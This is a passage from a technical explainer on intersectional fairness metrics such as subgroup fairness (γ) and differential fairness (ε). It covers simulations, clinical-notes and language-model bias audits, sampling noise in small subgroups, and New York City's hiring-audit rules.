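The table has two interaction-only rows because the study's simulation doesn't match its definition. With equally large subgroups, only a checkerboard pattern satisfies the definition, as in the gerrymandered classifier that accepts Black men and white women. The simulation instead applies a separate effect only to Black women. This lowers the averages for women and for Black people, which creates single-attribute gaps. The headscarf ban has the same pattern, so it wouldn't meet the definition either.

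The study also used two measures from *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019). Elift divides each subgroup's rate by the population average and takes the largest absolute logarithm of these ratios. Like γ, it compares subgroups with the average, but it uses a ratio, as ε does, and doesn't weight subgroups by size. Slift divides one subgroup's rate by another's, so it is ε for the favourable outcome alone. Because the average always lies between the highest and lowest rates, elift is never more than slift and never less than half of it.

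For the invented rates, the measures have these values:

| Type of bias | γ | elift | slift and ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.025 | 0.223 | 0.405 |
| Interaction-only, as defined | 0.025 | 0.223 | 0.405 |
| Interaction-only, as simulated | 0.038 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| Combined | 0.044 | 0.460 | 0.693 |

The first two rows have identical values on every measure, although the disparity in the first involves no interaction between attributes and the disparity in the second comes only from interaction. This is because, when subgroups are equally large, these measures depend only on the set of rates, not on which subgroup has which rate. Including single-attribute groups, such as women as a whole, doesn't change γ in any row. An auditor who looked at each group's score would still see the difference, because women as a whole score 0.025 in the first row and 0 in the second.

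With real data, elift and γ can pick up disparities in very different groups. Morina and colleagues report that 30% of white men in the Adult data had high incomes, compared with 6% of Black women. Women in the "other" race category determined elift, but that group is so small that it would barely affect γ.

### What the loan simulation found

Each simulated dataset has 10,000 loan applicants. Gender and race are independent and evenly split, so there are about 2,500 people in each subgroup. Applicants have an education, an income and savings, which affect the size and length of the loan they ask for. All of these influence approval. Gender and race can affect approval through those features, and they also change the approval threshold directly. Kanubala and Valera set the strength of the direct effects:

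| Dataset | Gender | Race | Extra effect for Black women | Largest difference between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Interaction-only | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

Kanubala and Valera calculated γ, elift and slift on the simulated decisions. All three were lowest with no bias, then rose from single-attribute to interaction-only to additive to combined bias. They calculated ε only on the predictions of a logistic regression model trained on each dataset, again with a small constant added to the counts. The measures they applied to these predictions were again higher under additive bias. They conclude that the measures respond more strongly to additive bias than to interactions, and that ε doesn't distinguish the two.

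The second conclusion is right and follows from the formulas alone. The first is doubtful. The largest direct difference between subgroups was 2.00 in the interaction-only data and 1.75 in the additive data. If subgroups had differed only in these direct effects, slift should have been at least as high for interaction-only bias as for additive bias, apart from chance. It was lower, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the effects through education and income. The ranking may therefore reflect the amount of disparity in each dataset rather than its type.

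The study also rescaled every measure so that its lowest value across the five datasets was 0 and its highest was 1. The near-zero values for the unbiased data therefore don't show that the measures avoid false alarms, since the lowest-scoring dataset would get a zero whatever its original value. In a separate test, Kanubala and Valera strengthened the interaction while keeping the other direct effects at zero, and every measure they tried on the decisions rose steadily. So γ, elift and slift pick up interaction-only bias, but a high value doesn't show which type of bias is present.

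Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, test for interactions directly. They had language models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questionnaire items, varying six attributes such as caste, religion and gender identity. For each pair of attribute values, they predicted the ratings by adding up the separate effects, then tested whether the ratings differed from the prediction. They compared this test with a common rule that calls a combination intersectional if it is farther from the average than either attribute alone. On simulated data without any interactions, the common rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations, while their test wrongly flagged 0.09.

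On real answers from 13 open models, the common rule flagged 7.1% of combinations and the additive test flagged 3.0%, with little overlap between the two sets. In every model, the strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. The additive test can't replace γ or ε because it ignores additive bias by design. A lender with the approval rates in the additive row would pass the test, even though Black women have the lowest chance of getting a loan.

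### Words that cast doubt on patients

Testimonial injustice means giving someone's word less credit because of prejudice. Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023), in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, looked for signs of it in physicians' notes written at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The notes come from MIMIC-III, a research dataset of intensive-care patients. The protected attributes were gender (female or male) and race (Asian, Black, Latino or white), which together give eight subgroups.

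The researchers searched for four kinds of words:

- **Evidential words**, such as "complains" and "tells me", report what a patient said without endorsing it.
- **Judgmental words**, such as "claims" and "insists", cast doubt on it.
- **Negative words** include "combative" and "exaggerate".
- **Stigmatising words** include "faking" and "cheat".

For each patient and each kind of word, they divided the number of such words in the patient's records by the number of records. They counted the patient as treated unjustly if the result was more than 10% of the highest value for any patient, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

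They first compared the genders and then the races, requiring one group's rate to be more than 80% of the other's, and found no violations. For pairs of subgroups, they set ε at 0.01, which allows rates to differ by about 1%. Eight subgroups form 28 pairs, so the four kinds of words gave 112 comparisons, and 110 of them violated the limit. For subgroup fairness, they set γ at 95% of the highest score for each kind of word and reported 69 violations in 112 comparisons.

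These results can't prove Andrews and colleagues' conclusion that single-attribute measures miss injustices that intersectional ones reveal, because they allowed single-attribute groups to differ by 20% but subgroups by only 1%. An ε of 0.01 is also too strict for subgroups of this size. If 10% of the 512 Asian women were above the cutoff, one more patient above it would raise their rate by about 2% and could exceed the limit. The γ limit produces a violation for every kind of word, however small the disparities, because the highest score is always above 95% of itself.

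The counts of 110 and 69 therefore mostly reflect the limits and don't show that ε is the more sensitive measure. It is also unclear how the researchers got 112 comparisons for γ, since comparing eight subgroups with the average for four kinds of words would give 32.

The worst-off subgroup also differed between the measures. With ε, white patients fared worst, followed by Black women. With γ, the worst-off were Latina women for evidential words, Black men for judgmental words, Latino men for negative words and Black women for stigmatising words. The researchers suggest that the ε result arose because white patients had many more records. But group size should affect only γ, so the difference between the measures is the opposite of what would be expected from their definitions. Raw totals may have entered the ε calculation by mistake. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 500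 records from each subgroup, white patients no longer fared worst on any kind of word.

Their published word totals allow a rough check. Dividing the evidential words for each subgroup by its number of patients gives an average of 7.1 words per 100 records, with these differences:

| Subgroup | Patients | Evidential words per 100 records | Distance from average | Distance × population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
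| White men | 20,317 | 6.5 | −0.6 | 0.27 |
| Black women | 2,522 | 8.8 | +1.7 | 0.10 |
| White women | 15,399 | 7.3 | +0.2 | 0.08 |
| Latina women | 662 | 10.5 | +3.4 | 0.05 |
| Black men | 2,041 | 7.7 | +0.6 | 0.03 |
| Asian men | 690 | 5.5 | −1.6 | 0.03 |
| Latino men | 1,041 | 8.2 | +1.1 | 0.03 |
| Asian women | 512 | 8.0 | +0.9 | 0.01 |

These are average word counts, not shares of patients above the cutoff, but the two comparisons work the same way. Latina women have the highest average and Asian men the lowest, a ratio of 1.92 (logarithm 0.65). The weighted comparison ranks white men first because they are nearly half of the patients and their average is slightly below the overall average. Latina women rank fourth, even though their average is by far the farthest from the overall average.

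The patient numbers are uncertain because they add up to 43,184, while the paper gives a total of 32,864. Patients with several diagnoses may have been counted more than once. The word counts also weaken the claim that only combinations of attributes reveal a disparity. Asian patients had 72% as many evidential words as Latino patients, which would fail the 80% test on race alone.

The word lists can't show whether a physician doubted a patient or simply wrote down a complaint. Andrews and colleagues also ran no significance tests, and chance can produce differences between subgroups. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, audited two clinical prediction models, one for bleeding linked to antidepressants and one for stroke. They found larger disparities between intersectional subgroups than between single-attribute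 groups, but most were about as large as random assignment to groups would have produced.

### Both measures in an audit of language models

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) reports both γ and ε for six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A typical question describes a Black man and a white woman, then asks which of them was trying to buy drugs. The text contains the answer in the clear version but not in the unclear version, where the right answer is "unknown". The favourable outcome is an answer that goes against the stereotype.

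| Attributes and version | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Race and economic status, clear | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.36 to 1.11 |
| Race and gender, clear | 0.00 to 0.02 | 2.37 for Llama-3, infinite for the other five |
| Race and economic status, unclear | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.09 for Llama-3, infinite for the other five |
| Race and gender, unclear | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 for Llama-3, zero for two models, infinite for three |

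Boufaied and colleagues conclude that γ can mask disparities that ε reveals. This is plausible for race and economic status, where an ε of 1.11 means that one subgroup got some outcome three times as often as another. But a γ of 0.03 isn't small here. Fifteen race labels and two levels of status make 30 subgroups, and a subgroup with a thirtieth of the people couldn't score above 0.032.

The infinite values seem to come from the choice of questions rather than from how the models treat people. On unclear questions, most models nearly always answered "unknown", so favourable outcomes were rare and some subgroups had none. Favourable outcomes were also rare on the clear questions about race and gender. The audit's bias scores imply that the five models with an infinite ε went against the stereotype only 0.5% to 3% of the time when they named someone. But these models were right on 84% to 93%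 of the questions, so the correct answer must usually have matched the stereotype. Llama-3 has a finite ε probably because it made more mistakes. The audit doesn't give the rates for individual subgroups that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an older test of job applications, gives figures by subgroup. It had GPT score résumés that were similar except for the applicant's name. Compared with white men, the chance of being hired was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. If the effects of race and gender had added up, Black women would have had the same chance as white men, so the interaction effect is 1.7 points. The gap between the best-off and worst-off subgroups is 3.1 points. If the four subgroups were equally large, γ would be about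 0.005, the value for Black men, who are farthest from the average.

The value of ε depends on the hiring rates, which can't be calculated from these gaps alone. It would be about 0.06 if 50% of white male applicants were hired, and about 0.62 if 5% were.

Newer audits of this kind often omit the results for combined subgroups that both measures need. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 models on Black and white, male and female versions of each application, but reported only the overall gaps for race and gender. A gerrymandered model, fair on race and on gender but not on their combinations, could have passed both comparisons. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight combinations of gender, race and education in credit, hiring and rental housing. The models favoured women, Black applicants and people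 with degrees, so white men without degrees would come last even if the three effects were simply additive.

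## Subgroups with few members: how sampling noise affects each measure

Suppose a lender accepts every applicant with the same 50% probability. An auditor samples 400 applicants, 20 from each of 20 subgroups, and calculates each subgroup's acceptance rate. By chance alone, the highest of the 20 rates averages about 71% over many such samples, and the lowest about 29%. Those two rates give an ε of 0.89, as if one subgroup were 2.4 times as likely as another to get a loan. They give a γ of only 0.01, because each subgroup is 5% of the sample.

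The same calculation for other samples, again with a true rate of 50% for everyone, gives these values:

| Sample | Expected highest rate | Expected lowest rate | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 subgroups of 100 | 55% | 45% | 0.21 | 0.013 |
| 20 subgroups of 20 | 71% | 29% | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| 20 subgroups of 200 | 57% | 43% | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 20 subgroups of 2,000 | 52% | 48% | 0.08 | 0.001 |

The first two rows could describe the same 400 people. Splitting them into more subgroups quadruples ε and slightly lowers γ. Even with 200 people in every subgroup, chance alone pushes ε above 0.223, the value that corresponds to the four-fifths rule.

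γ makes the opposite error. Suppose a second lender has 10,000 applicants and accepts half of them, but refuses all 20 members of one small subgroup. At a 50% acceptance rate, 20 refusals out of 20 would happen by chance about once in a million times. The subgroup's γ score is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, a tenth of what the fair lender got from noise. Its ε is infinite.

The evidence for a given gap grows with the square root of the subgroup's size, but neither measure weights gaps this way. γ multiplies the gap by the subgroup's share of the population, which overcorrects for noise, and ε doesn't correct for noise. Suppose a population of 100,000 has an average acceptance rate of 50%. A subgroup of 100 people with a rate of 40% and a subgroup of 10,000 with a rate of 49% are both about two standard errors below average, so the evidence against chance is about equally strong. But the larger subgroup's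 γ score is ten times as high (0.001 against 0.0001), while the smaller subgroup's rate is about ten times as far from the average in logarithms, the scale ε uses (0.22 against 0.02).

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They trained models on 20 random splits of Adult and COMPAS and plotted every subgroup's γ score against its size. No single cutoff for γ separated the statistically significant disparities from the rest.

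### Why the extremes are too far apart on average

Sampling noise makes the observed gap between the best-off and worst-off subgroups too large on average, because chance has usually pushed the highest observed rate above that subgroup's true rate. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects six common summary measures, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the largest distance from the average. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 equal groups with known true rates. Every measure was too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem more unequal by language than by age only because the data contain more languages than age bands.

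They then looked for a measure with a bias that an auditor can calculate and remove, and found one in the variance of the groups' rates. The expected variance of the observed rates equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. For the fair lender, the true variance is zero and each subgroup's rate has a sampling variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125. The observed rates will therefore have a variance of about 0.0125, or a standard deviation of 11 points. The correction has three steps:

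1. Calculate the variance of the observed rates.
2. Estimate each group's sampling variance as *Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n*, where *Y* is its observed rate and *n* its size.
3. Subtract the average of these estimates from the variance, and report zero if the result is negative.

An auditor also needs a margin of error. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. But every new sample adds a second round of chance to the first, so the corrected variance is again too high. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each bootstrap sample, 2*Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n* − *Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n*², and call the result the double-corrected variance. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true variance 95% of the time:

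| True rates | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all the groups had the same true rate, the uncorrected intervals missed that fact every time.

The correction also changed a conclusion about the Adult data. Lum and colleagues trained a model with 87.3% accuracy and compared how often it correctly identified high earners across five racial groups and across eight age bands. The uncorrected intervals showed a clear disparity by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both, so the data were consistent with equal rates but didn't establish them.

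Using the variance means replacing ε and γ rather than correcting them, because the bias of a highest-to-lowest ratio has no formula as simple as the variance's. The variance counts every subgroup equally, whereas γ gives small subgroups less weight. But the variance doesn't show which subgroup fares worst. It is most useful for checking whether the rates differ by more than chance would explain before interpreting a large ε.

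### Pseudo-counts and the empty cell

Some subgroup will often have no cases of an outcome, which makes ε infinite. Foulds and colleagues deal with this by adding a small number α to the count of each outcome in each subgroup (this α has nothing to do with the population share in γ). For a yes-or-no decision, the estimated acceptance rate becomes

(number accepted + α) / (number of people + 2α).

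The parameter α sets a Dirichlet prior, a starting belief about the rates, which the auditor then updates with the data. This amounts to adding α acceptances and α refusals to each subgroup's actual counts.

Suppose a lender accepts none of the 20 people in one subgroup and 10 of the 20 in another. With α = 1, the estimated acceptance rates are 1/22 and 11/22, so their ratio is 11 and ε is 2.40. With α = 0.5, the ratio is 21 and ε is 3.04. With α = 0.1, the ratio is 101 and ε is 4.62. Each value of ε is finite, but it depends largely on the auditor's choice of α.

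Pseudo-counts do much less to correct ordinary sampling noise. If the fair lender happens to accept 14 of 20 people in one subgroup and 6 of 20 in another, setting α to 1 lowers ε only from 0.85 to 0.76.

Adding the same pseudo-count α to each outcome can create a disparity, because it pulls every rate towards 50% rather than towards the population average. Suppose 2% of a very large subgroup gets some outcome, and nobody in a subgroup of five does. With α = 1, the estimate for the small subgroup is 1/7, or 14%. It seems to get the outcome about seven times as often as the large one, and ε is 1.97. For rare outcomes, an auditor should choose pseudo-counts in proportion to the overall rates.

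### Borrowing information from related subgroups

A better estimate for a small subgroup can draw on larger groups that share its attributes. If the data include only a few Black women born abroad, the rates for women, for Black people and for foreign-born people still carry some information about them. Foulds and colleagues built this into a hierarchical logistic regression, which estimates each subgroup's rate as follows:

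1. A logistic regression estimates a separate effect for each value of each attribute and adds the effects up. The sum is a prediction of the subgroup's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of getting the outcome.
2. The subgroup's own log-odds can differ from this prediction, but large differences are less likely than small ones.
3. The data determine how far subgroups typically differ from their predictions.
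4. The final estimate is a compromise between the prediction and the subgroup's observed rate, and the observed rate counts for more in larger subgroups.

For example, suppose the attributes predict an acceptance rate of 50%, the log-odds of subgroups typically differ from the prediction by 0.5, and one subgroup's observed rate is 20%. The estimate for that subgroup is about 36% if it has 15 people and close to 20% if it has 1,500.

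To see how the methods cope with sparse data, Foulds and colleagues compared estimates from 1% of each dataset with the consensus of all their models on the full data. These are the average errors:

| Method | ε, Adult | ε, COMPAS | γ, Adult | γ, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 2.105 | 0.541 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Pseudo-counts | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
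| Bayesian hierarchical regression | 0.341 | 0.393 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

The income labels in the full Adult data have an ε of 1.98 and a γ of 0.046. The typical error in ε when estimated from observed rates was therefore larger than ε itself, and the error in γ was more than half of γ. Foulds and colleagues had expected γ to be somewhat steadier because it gives little weight to small groups and uses differences instead of ratios. It was steadier, but the samples were still far too small to estimate it accurately.

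They also tested how well each model predicted subgroup rates in new data. In every comparison, the most accurate model was a fully Bayesian one, which averages over all plausible parameter values instead of picking the best ones. They recommend the hierarchical model because, although it was never the most accurate, it was the only one that always predicted better than both observed rates and pseudo-counts.

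The estimate of ε also depends on when the auditor averages. Foulds and colleagues got good results by averaging each subgroup's rate over many plausible sets of rates and then calculating ε once. When they instead calculated ε for every set and took the median, the result was sometimes far from the known true value in simulated data. This is probably the same problem as with the bootstrap, since in every set some subgroups' rates are too high or too low by chance.

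Bias amplification is even harder to estimate because it is the difference between two noisy values of ε. On small samples, the methods gave conflicting results about whether a model had reduced or increased inequality, but on the full data they all showed an increase. For the commercial COMPAS program, the hierarchical model estimated amplification at about 0.5, with a 50% probability that it lay between 0.35 and 0.65.

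Borrowing information from related subgroups is risky mainly because it assumes that a small subgroup's rate is roughly what its separate attributes predict. If a lender discriminates only against Black women, and the data include 15 of them, the model will pull their estimated approval rate towards the rates of other women and other Black people. That hides part of the interaction effect, which an intersectional audit is supposed to find.

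### Testing each subgroup against chance

An auditor can also test each subgroup separately instead of computing one overall number. Ferrara and colleagues compare a subgroup's rate with that of everyone else. If both groups have at least 30 cases of each outcome, they use a standard test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise, they start from a flat prior and simulate many sets of rates that fit the data. They count the disparity as significant if the middle 95% of the simulated gaps, called a credible interval, excludes zero.

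They also worked out how many refusals a small subgroup needs before the result is significant:

| Share of everyone refused | Refusals needed in a small subgroup |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 |
| 40% | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 9 of 10 |
| 90% | 35 of 35 |

In the last row, no subgroup with fewer than 35 people can show a significant disadvantage, even if the system refuses every member. Ferrara and colleagues call this a resolution limit.

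Statistical testing gave more consistent results than a fixed cutoff of 10 percentage points. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the cutoff indicated a violation in about half of the 20 random splits, while the test found none in any split. In the Adult dataset, the test found a significant disparity in a large subgroup that the cutoff missed because the gap was below 10 points.

Testing many subgroups brings back some of the original problem. For the fair lender, a subgroup of 20 members counts as significantly different if it has at least 15 acceptances or at most 5. Each subgroup has about a 4% chance of that, so at least one of the 20 subgroups will reach one of those thresholds in more than half of audits. Auditors can correct for the number of tests, but then a small subgroup's acceptance count must be even more extreme to count as significant.

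*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns the test into a measure of the gap's size. The measure counts only the part of the gap that chance can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. If a subgroup is 20 points behind and the interval runs from 5 to 35 points, the measure is 5 points. If the interval includes zero, the measure is zero.

The same paper shows what can happen when training ignores noise. On German Credit, a dataset about loan risk, the training subgroups averaged only 16 people, and almost none had a significant disparity. A penalty that reduced every observed gap raised log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, roughly what a model gets by giving everyone a 50% probability. A penalty that mostly ignored gaps that chance could explain left log loss at about 0.53. The paper acknowledges that this second penalty also does little for a small subgroup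 with a real disparity that the data can't confirm.

### Who bears the errors

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small intersectional groups create a moral problem as well as a statistical one. They set out criteria for a solution and use simple hypothesis tests to illustrate how one might work. Such tests raise a moral concern because the smaller a group is, the worse its treatment must be before the test detects a disadvantage. If a system refuses half of all people, the test detects a disadvantage for a group of 10 only when its refusal rate reaches 90%. The threshold is about 60% for a group of 100 and about 51% for a group of 10,000.

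A Black woman faced the same obstacle in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, where the court was unwilling to find discrimination from a shortfall of two promotions. Statistical caution in such a case harms the people in the small group whenever the test misses a real disparity. If the auditor instead acts on every gap, some corrections will be for differences that don't exist, and those corrections will harm other people. The auditor can use statistics to work out how often each error will happen, but not to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one case of discrimination.

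A measure for small subgroups should keep chance from looking like discrimination, and it should show how badly a group fares even when the group is small. γ does fairly well on the first requirement but fails the second. ε meets the second but fails the first, because a fair system also produces a large ε when its subgroups are small. This makes ε's sensitivity to real harm in small groups less useful than it seems.

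Auditors often avoid the problem by merging small groups or leaving them out. Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans with the "other" category in the Adult data because both had so few people. Merging can't raise the observed ε, for the same reason that dropping an attribute can't. Leaving a subgroup out can't raise it either. Merging can raise or lower γ. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups may further marginalise their members. New York City's rules on hiring audits nevertheless let auditors exclude categories with less than 2% of the data.

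### Enough data overall, or enough in every subgroup

The uniform convergence theorem's guarantee for γ depends on the total number of people in the sample, but an auditor needs enough people in every subgroup to estimate ε.

Foulds and colleagues expect most audits to involve no more than 32 subgroups. Estimating a rate of about 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 384 people, so 32 subgroups of equal size would require 12,288. But if the smallest subgroup is 0.1% of the population, a random sample would need 384,000 people to include 384 of its members.

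The auditor can avoid this by sampling each subgroup separately. ε depends only on the rates within subgroups, not their population shares, so 384 people from each are as good as a huge random sample. Buolamwini and Gebru did something similar when they built their own collection of portraits instead of relying on ones with few darker-skinned faces. Computing γ also requires the population shares, but a census may provide them. Separate sampling works only if each subgroup has enough people and the auditor can find them.

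Estimating ε precisely requires larger subgroups when an outcome is rare, because ε is based on the logarithm of a rate. The standard error of that logarithm is approximately √((1 − *a*)/(*na*)), where *a* is the rate and *n* is the number of people. A standard error of 0.05 requires 400 people if the rate is 50% but 7,600 if it is 5%. Precision therefore depends on the number of cases of the rarer outcome in each subgroup, which for fraud flags or loan refusals may be far smaller than the subgroup itself.

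### What an auditor can conclude from 15 people

Suppose a system refuses half of all people and 12 of the 15 in one subgroup. Twelve refusals are just enough to count as a significant disparity by Ferrara and colleagues' test. The subgroup's observed acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% credible interval from about 7% to 46%. The auditor can say that the subgroup probably fares worse than average, but not whether the gap is 4 points or 43. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the average could be from 0.1 to 1.9, so reporting a single value of ε would imply far more precision than the data support.

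If the auditor picked this subgroup because it had the worst rate of 20, 12 refusals are no longer enough. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the 20 tests raises the requirement to 14 refusals out of 15.

With 10 refusals out of 15, the result isn't significant, and the interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 15% to 59%. That range includes both equal treatment and an acceptance rate less than a third of the average. A non-significant result is also weak evidence of fairness. If the subgroup's true acceptance rate were 25%, half the average, a sample of 15 people would produce a significant result less than half the time. And if the system refuses 80% or more of everyone, even 15 refusals out of 15 would not be significant.

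An auditor should therefore report the result for such a subgroup as inconclusive, not as evidence of fair treatment, and include the counts, the interval and the chance that the test would have detected a real disparity. If the system is automated, an auditor can also submit the same application many times, changing only the race or sex, as the résumé experiments did. This can show whether the system responds directly to race or sex, even when the subgroup has few real applicants, but not whether it disadvantages the subgroup through income or education.

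The margin of error also applies only to how the system would treat other people from the same subgroup. If the 15 are everyone from the subgroup who applied that year, the 12 refusals are a complete count, and the auditor can examine each one.

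## New York City's hiring audits: comparison with the most selected group

Since July 2023, employers in New York City who use software to screen applicants have had to publish how it treats applicants of each combination of sex and race. Local Law 144 of 2021 bans the use of an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. The audit compares each group with the most selected group without accounting for group size, so its main figure is close to the ε of differential fairness.

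### What the auditor calculates

The calculation is set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that decides who moves forward, the auditor does the following:

1. Divide the number of people selected in each category by the number who applied. This is the category's selection rate.
2. Divide each selection rate by that of the most selected category. This is the category's impact ratio.
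3. Do this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.
4. Report how many people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown.

The categories come from the EEO-1, a form employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories give 14 combinations.

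The employer must post the counts, rates and impact ratios on its website. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with them while using a tool that selects one group half as often as another.

Employers that use the same tool may share an audit based on their pooled data, but pooling can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer selects half of 900 men and half of 900 women, and another selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.94 in the pooled data but 0.40 at the second employer.

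### The city's sample table

The rules include a sample audit of a résumé-screening tool that selected 47.5% of 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. The first four columns of figures below come from the sample. The fifth shows how many more or fewer applicants the tool selected from each category than it would have at the average rate. The sixth is that number divided by 2,571, which is the category's γ score.

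| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Selections above or below average | γ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 | +19.2 | 0.0075 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 | +14.4 | 0.0056 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 | +14.0 | 0.0054 |
| Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 | −0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Native American men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 | −0.4 | 0.0002 |
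| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 | −5.2 | 0.0020 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 | −2.9 | 0.0011 |
| Multiracial men | 115 | 52 | 45.2% | 0.866 | −2.7 | 0.0010 |
| Multiracial women | 98 | 44 | 44.9% | 0.860 | −2.6 | 0.0010 |
| Hispanic men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.841 | −7.4 | 0.0029 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 | −8.3 | 0.0032 |
| Pacific Islander men | 87 | 37 | 42.5% | 0.815 | −4.4 | 0.0017 |
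| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 | −12.4 | 0.0048 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 | −1.1 | 0.0004 |

Native American women have the lowest impact ratio, 0.789, and the absolute value of its natural logarithm is 0.237. The same calculation for rejections gives 0.207, since the tool rejected 58.8% of Native American women and 47.8% of white men. ε is the larger of the two values, 0.237, and comes from comparing the selection rates of white men and Native American women.

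Over the same 14 categories, γ is 0.0075, the score for white men, who have 19 more selections than they would at the average rate. Among groups selected at below-average rates, Black men have the highest score, with a shortfall of 12 selections. Native American women are one selection short and have the third-lowest score in the table. If the tool had selected one more of them, their impact ratio would have been 0.902, so their position at the bottom by impact ratio could easily be chance.

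The audit by sex alone shows almost no disparity, with an impact ratio of 0.979 for women. But Asian women were selected 88% as often as Asian men, while Black women were selected more often than Black men, and these differences partly cancel when the racial groups are combined.

This kind of comparison makes it easy to catch a mistake in the city's table for race, which lists 408 Hispanic applicants with a selection rate of 50%. In the table that combines race and sex, the rates for Hispanic men and women are 43.9% and 43.2%, so the overall rate can't be 50% if the two tables describe the same people. The combined table has 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 172. With those counts, their impact ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.84, and they go from the second most selected racial category to the least selected, just below Black applicants.

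With the corrected counts, the three groupings compare as follows:

| Grouping | Lowest impact ratio | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.0025 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.842 | 0.172 | 0.0129 |
| Combinations | 0.789 | 0.237 | 0.0075 |

An official reading the impact ratios would start with the 17 Native American women. Someone reading the γ scores would start with white applicants as a whole, who have 33 more selections than the average rate would give them. Both should notice Black men, who have the second-lowest impact ratio and the largest shortfall of any combination of race and sex.

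### The four-fifths rule and the missing refusals

The city took its comparison from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group. In the sample audit, only Native American women fall below that threshold.

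The rule translates directly into ε if only selections count:

1. The rule requires lowest rate / highest rate ≥ 0.8.
2. Taking logarithms gives log(lowest rate) − log(highest rate) ≥ log 0.8.
3. Reversing the signs gives log(highest rate) − log(lowest rate) ≤ −log 0.8 = 0.223.

But ε also covers refusals, and the rule doesn't. If the highest selection rate is *h* and the lowest is exactly 0.8*h*, the worst-off group's refusal rate is (1 − 0.8*h*)/(1 − *h*) times the best-off group's. That ratio is below 1.25 when few people get through and grows without limit as *h* approaches 100%:

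| Highest selection rate | Lowest selection rate | Impact ratio | Ratio of refusal rates | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.223 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.223 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.588 |
| 95% | 76% | 0.80 | 4.80 | 1.569 |

If the most selected group's selection rate is below 55.6%, an impact ratio of 0.8 means an ε of 0.223. Above 55.6%, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule and have a much larger ε.

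This matters most for tools that reject few people, such as background checks. If a check clears 99% of one group and 81% of another, the impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though members of the second group are 19 times as likely to fail the check (ε = 2.94). Any tool that clears more than 80% of every group passes the rule.

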